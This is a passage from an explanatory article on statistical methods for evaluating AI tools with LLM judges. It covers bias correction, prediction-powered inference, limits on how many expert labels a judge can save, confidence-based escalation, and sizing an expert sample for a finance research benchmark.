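| Corrected with Tool A's error rates | 55% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |
| Corrected with each tool's own error rates | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The shared correction makes the wrong ranking look more convincing. It undoes the shrinking of differences that Collot and colleagues described but magnifies the judge's favouritism by the same factor.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but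 the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues defend reusing error rates, arguing that the correction still works when the true pass rate changes, for example because a new version of a tool is better. This advantage requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an item is "met". Judges break that condition if they favour their own family's outputs, or if they credit hints and some tools hint more than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such variation by building the judge's error rates into the estimate, with a version for judges whose accuracy differs between groups of outputs.

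Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, separately for each system before sharing error rates between them. A clear difference in J is a reason not to share, but sharing can mislead even when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's real lead of 0.3 points into a statistically significant deficit of 8.9 points.

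### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of items, and experts label a small random sample that the judge has labelled too. The evaluator then adjusts the judge's score on the large set by the average difference between expert and judge on the small one:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the small set)

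Suppose the judge marks 55% of 5,000 items "met". On a further 200 items, experts mark 96 "met" (48%) and the judge marks 106 (53%). The corrected estimate is 55% + (48% − 53%), or 50%. The experts' 48% alone would have been slightly too low, because their sample happened to contain a smaller share of "met" items than the large set. This is visible in the judge's labels, which are "met" for 53% of the sample and 55% of the large set.

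The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge wrongly marked 15 of the 200 items "met" and five "not met", the margin is 4.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the experts' labels alone. A refinement gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, based on how closely they follow the experts'. Here the best weight is about 0.77, which moves the estimate to 49.5% and reduces the margin to 4.3 points. Experts working alone would need to label about 530 items to get the same margin.

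With the best weight, the weighted method is at least as precise as the experts' labels alone, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weight, and the estimate is unreliable with very few expert labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between a noisy estimate from a small expert-labelled set and a biased one from a large judge-labelled set. According to Fiedler, that paper found the weighted method more efficient than the sensitivity and specificity correction for yes/no labels.

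The main drawback is that each tool needs its own expert sample. The method can also fail if the experts' items aren't representative. If experts label last year's reports and the tool has since improved, the average difference between expert and judge may have changed even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't. The method also only partly corrected Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

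### The factor-of-two limit

How many expert labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the answer depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's labels and the experts'. However many items the judge labels, it can multiply the value of each expert label by at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

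The proof assumes yes/no labels, experts who label a random sample, and an unbiased method that uses only the labels and doesn't model the items themselves. It is meant for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. On a multiple-choice exam, for instance, a judge that must work out the answer itself will be wrong more often than a stronger model it evaluates.

The tool's score matters because two judges with the same agreement rate can add different amounts to the value of the expert labels. The judge in the last example agrees with experts on 90% of items when about half are "met". Its ρ² is 0.65, so it could multiply the value of the expert labels by up to 2.8. The judge in the earlier confusion matrix also agreed with the analyst on 90% of items, but 90% of the items in that set were "met". Its ρ² is 0.39, so its factor is only 1.6.

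The limit doesn't apply if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades. If it makes half as many, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In experiments with two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Rubric grading is often more favorable, because checking whether a report compares profit margins is easier than writing a good report. The finance judges' majority matched the analysts' on 90.4% of items, while the best tool met only about 70% of the criteria that passed the consistency filter, so the factor-of-two limit probably doesn't apply there. It would apply to a safety rubric that 99% of outputs pass, unless the judge agreed with experts on more than 99% of items.

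### Escalating uncertain items

Jung and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which of a judge's labels to accept. The evaluator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects a few hundred human labels. The judge gives a confidence score with each label. The evaluator starts by accepting only the most confident labels, then gradually lowers the confidence threshold, stopping before the upper bound on the disagreement rate exceeds 10%. Items below the threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold. If that model's confidence is also too low, the item remains undecided.

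Using the upper bound rather than the observed rate makes the procedure cautious. At 90% confidence, 20 disagreements among 300 accepted items give a bound of about 9%, which is acceptable. With 25 disagreements, the observed rate is only 8.3%, but the bound is nearly 11%, so the threshold is too low.

To produce a confidence score, the judge imitates several annotators, answering once for each after seeing examples of that annotator's choices. If its answers vary, the score is low. This worked better than asking the judge how confident it was, which produced overconfident scores.

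The main tests used human choices between two summaries or two chatbot answers. With 500 human labels to set the thresholds and a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the procedure decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, consistent with its design, which allows it to miss the target in one trial out of ten. Setting GPT-4's threshold by the observed agreement rate alone met the target in only 47.5% of trials.

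This plan measures errors among the labels it accepts, including errors that judges share, whereas a plan that checks only split items does not. It still allows up to 10% of those labels to be wrong, and the wrong ones could all concern the same criterion. Jung and colleagues also leave the remaining items undecided instead of sending them to experts. Dorner and colleagues point out that dropping such items from the score may introduce a new bias, because a judge may be uncertain more often about one system than another. For rubric grading, experts should label the undecided items or at least a random sample of them. At 55.7% coverage, labeling all of them would mean sending experts about 44% of the items.

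### Reporting scores with valid intervals

LLM judges' scores still need correcting when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a valid test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. In one case, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false significant difference about 37% of the time. For graded scores, the risk was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

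Arawjo recommends correcting the scores however good the agreement looks, and gives some rules for planning the expert sample:

- Experts label at least 30 randomly chosen items per system, and 15 is the absolute minimum.
- When two systems answer the same questions, experts label the same items for both.
- The evaluator tunes the judge's prompt on separate items. Adjusting it after looking at the expert sample makes the judge seem more accurate than it is.
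- The squared correlation between judge and expert should be at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for yes/no labels. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

A published score should also come with the judge's exact version and prompt, the correction method and the resulting interval. Fiedler recommends adding the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals. If these show that the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

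### Reviewing the criteria

None of these corrections helps if the rubric uses the wrong criteria. Experts should review the criteria before they label any items, because changing a criterion makes its existing labels useless.

Disagreement between judges can show reviewers which criteria to check first. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric software on reports about AI research, two judges disagreed on 27.9% of items that called for critical analysis, but on only about 15% of those that asked for lists or depth of coverage. Autorubric also lets a judge answer "cannot assess", and frequent use of that answer suggests that a criterion needs information the judge doesn't have. A judge can also miss one kind of error much more often than another when applying the same criterion. In another test, a judge recognised 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short, but only 14% of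 those that were too long.

Reviewers also need to see what the filters removed. In FinResearchBench II, the distinguishability filter dropped 31 criteria that no tool met. An analyst could read all of them in an hour and restore any that describe a real weakness. The 10,763 criteria that failed the consistency filter are too many to read, but a random sample of 150 would give a rough estimate of how many deserve rewording. A less strict agreement threshold would leave fewer criteria to recover.

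Finding criteria that are missing from the rubric takes a separate search. Two analysts read only the user's question, independently list what a good report must contain, and then compare their lists with the rubric. Suppose that for the Norvane question one analyst lists 12 requirements and the other lists 10, with eight in common. Together they have listed 14 different requirements, and if the rubric covers nine of these, it lacks five.

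The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

This suggests that one more requirement is missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that the analysts overlook things independently. Analysts with similar training probably overlook similar things, so more than one may be missing.

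At 20 minutes per list, two analysts would need about 13 hours for 20 questions and 69 hours for all 104 in FinResearchBench II. A sample of 20 can reveal a common gap, such as rubrics that never mention one-off write-downs, but it can't rule out rare ones. Even if the analysts found no serious gaps in the 20 rubrics, up to 14% of all the rubrics could still have one.

### The sample for one decision

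Suppose a team will replace its financial research tool if a new one has a significantly higher pass rate on criteria that analysts have already reviewed. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 55% to 65%. With expert labels alone, it needs 373 items per tool, by a standard calculation.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for reducing that number. If experts alone would need *n* items and the judge labels *N*, the number that experts still have to label is

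expert items = N ÷ [1 + (N ÷ n − 1) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

If the judge labels 3,000 items per tool, the formula gives these results:

| Squared correlation between judge and experts | Expert items per tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 373 |
| 0.4 | 236 |
| 0.6 | 162 |
| 0.8 | 83 |

More judge labels would only slightly reduce the number of items experts have to label. At a squared correlation of 0.6, experts would still have to label at least 149 items per tool even if the judge labelled an unlimited number.

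The team has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, and a small pilot could easily give 0.6 when the true value is 0.4, so planning for 236 items per tool is safer. If three analysts each spend two minutes labeling every item, the 472 items take about 47 hours of analyst time, compared with 75 hours without a judge.

Kim also shows that the team could use slightly fewer labels by assigning more of them to criteria on which the judge is less reliable. The reduction is at most about 13% in Kim's examples.

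The calculation ignores clustering within reports, so the team should spread the expert items over as many questions as possible and resample whole questions to get the interval for the difference. The team should also use the same questions and criteria for both tools. This will probably make the comparison more precise, because a criterion that is hard for one tool is often hard for the other. Clustering tends to make it less precise, so the pilot should check how strong the clustering is.

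If the team uses a panel of judges, the same expert labels can serve as the audit. A panel that is unanimous 85% of the time would agree on about 400 of the 472 items. If the analysts' majority contradicted four of those 400 labels, the team could be 95% confident that the error rate among unanimous labels was below about 2.3%, provided the errors didn't cluster.
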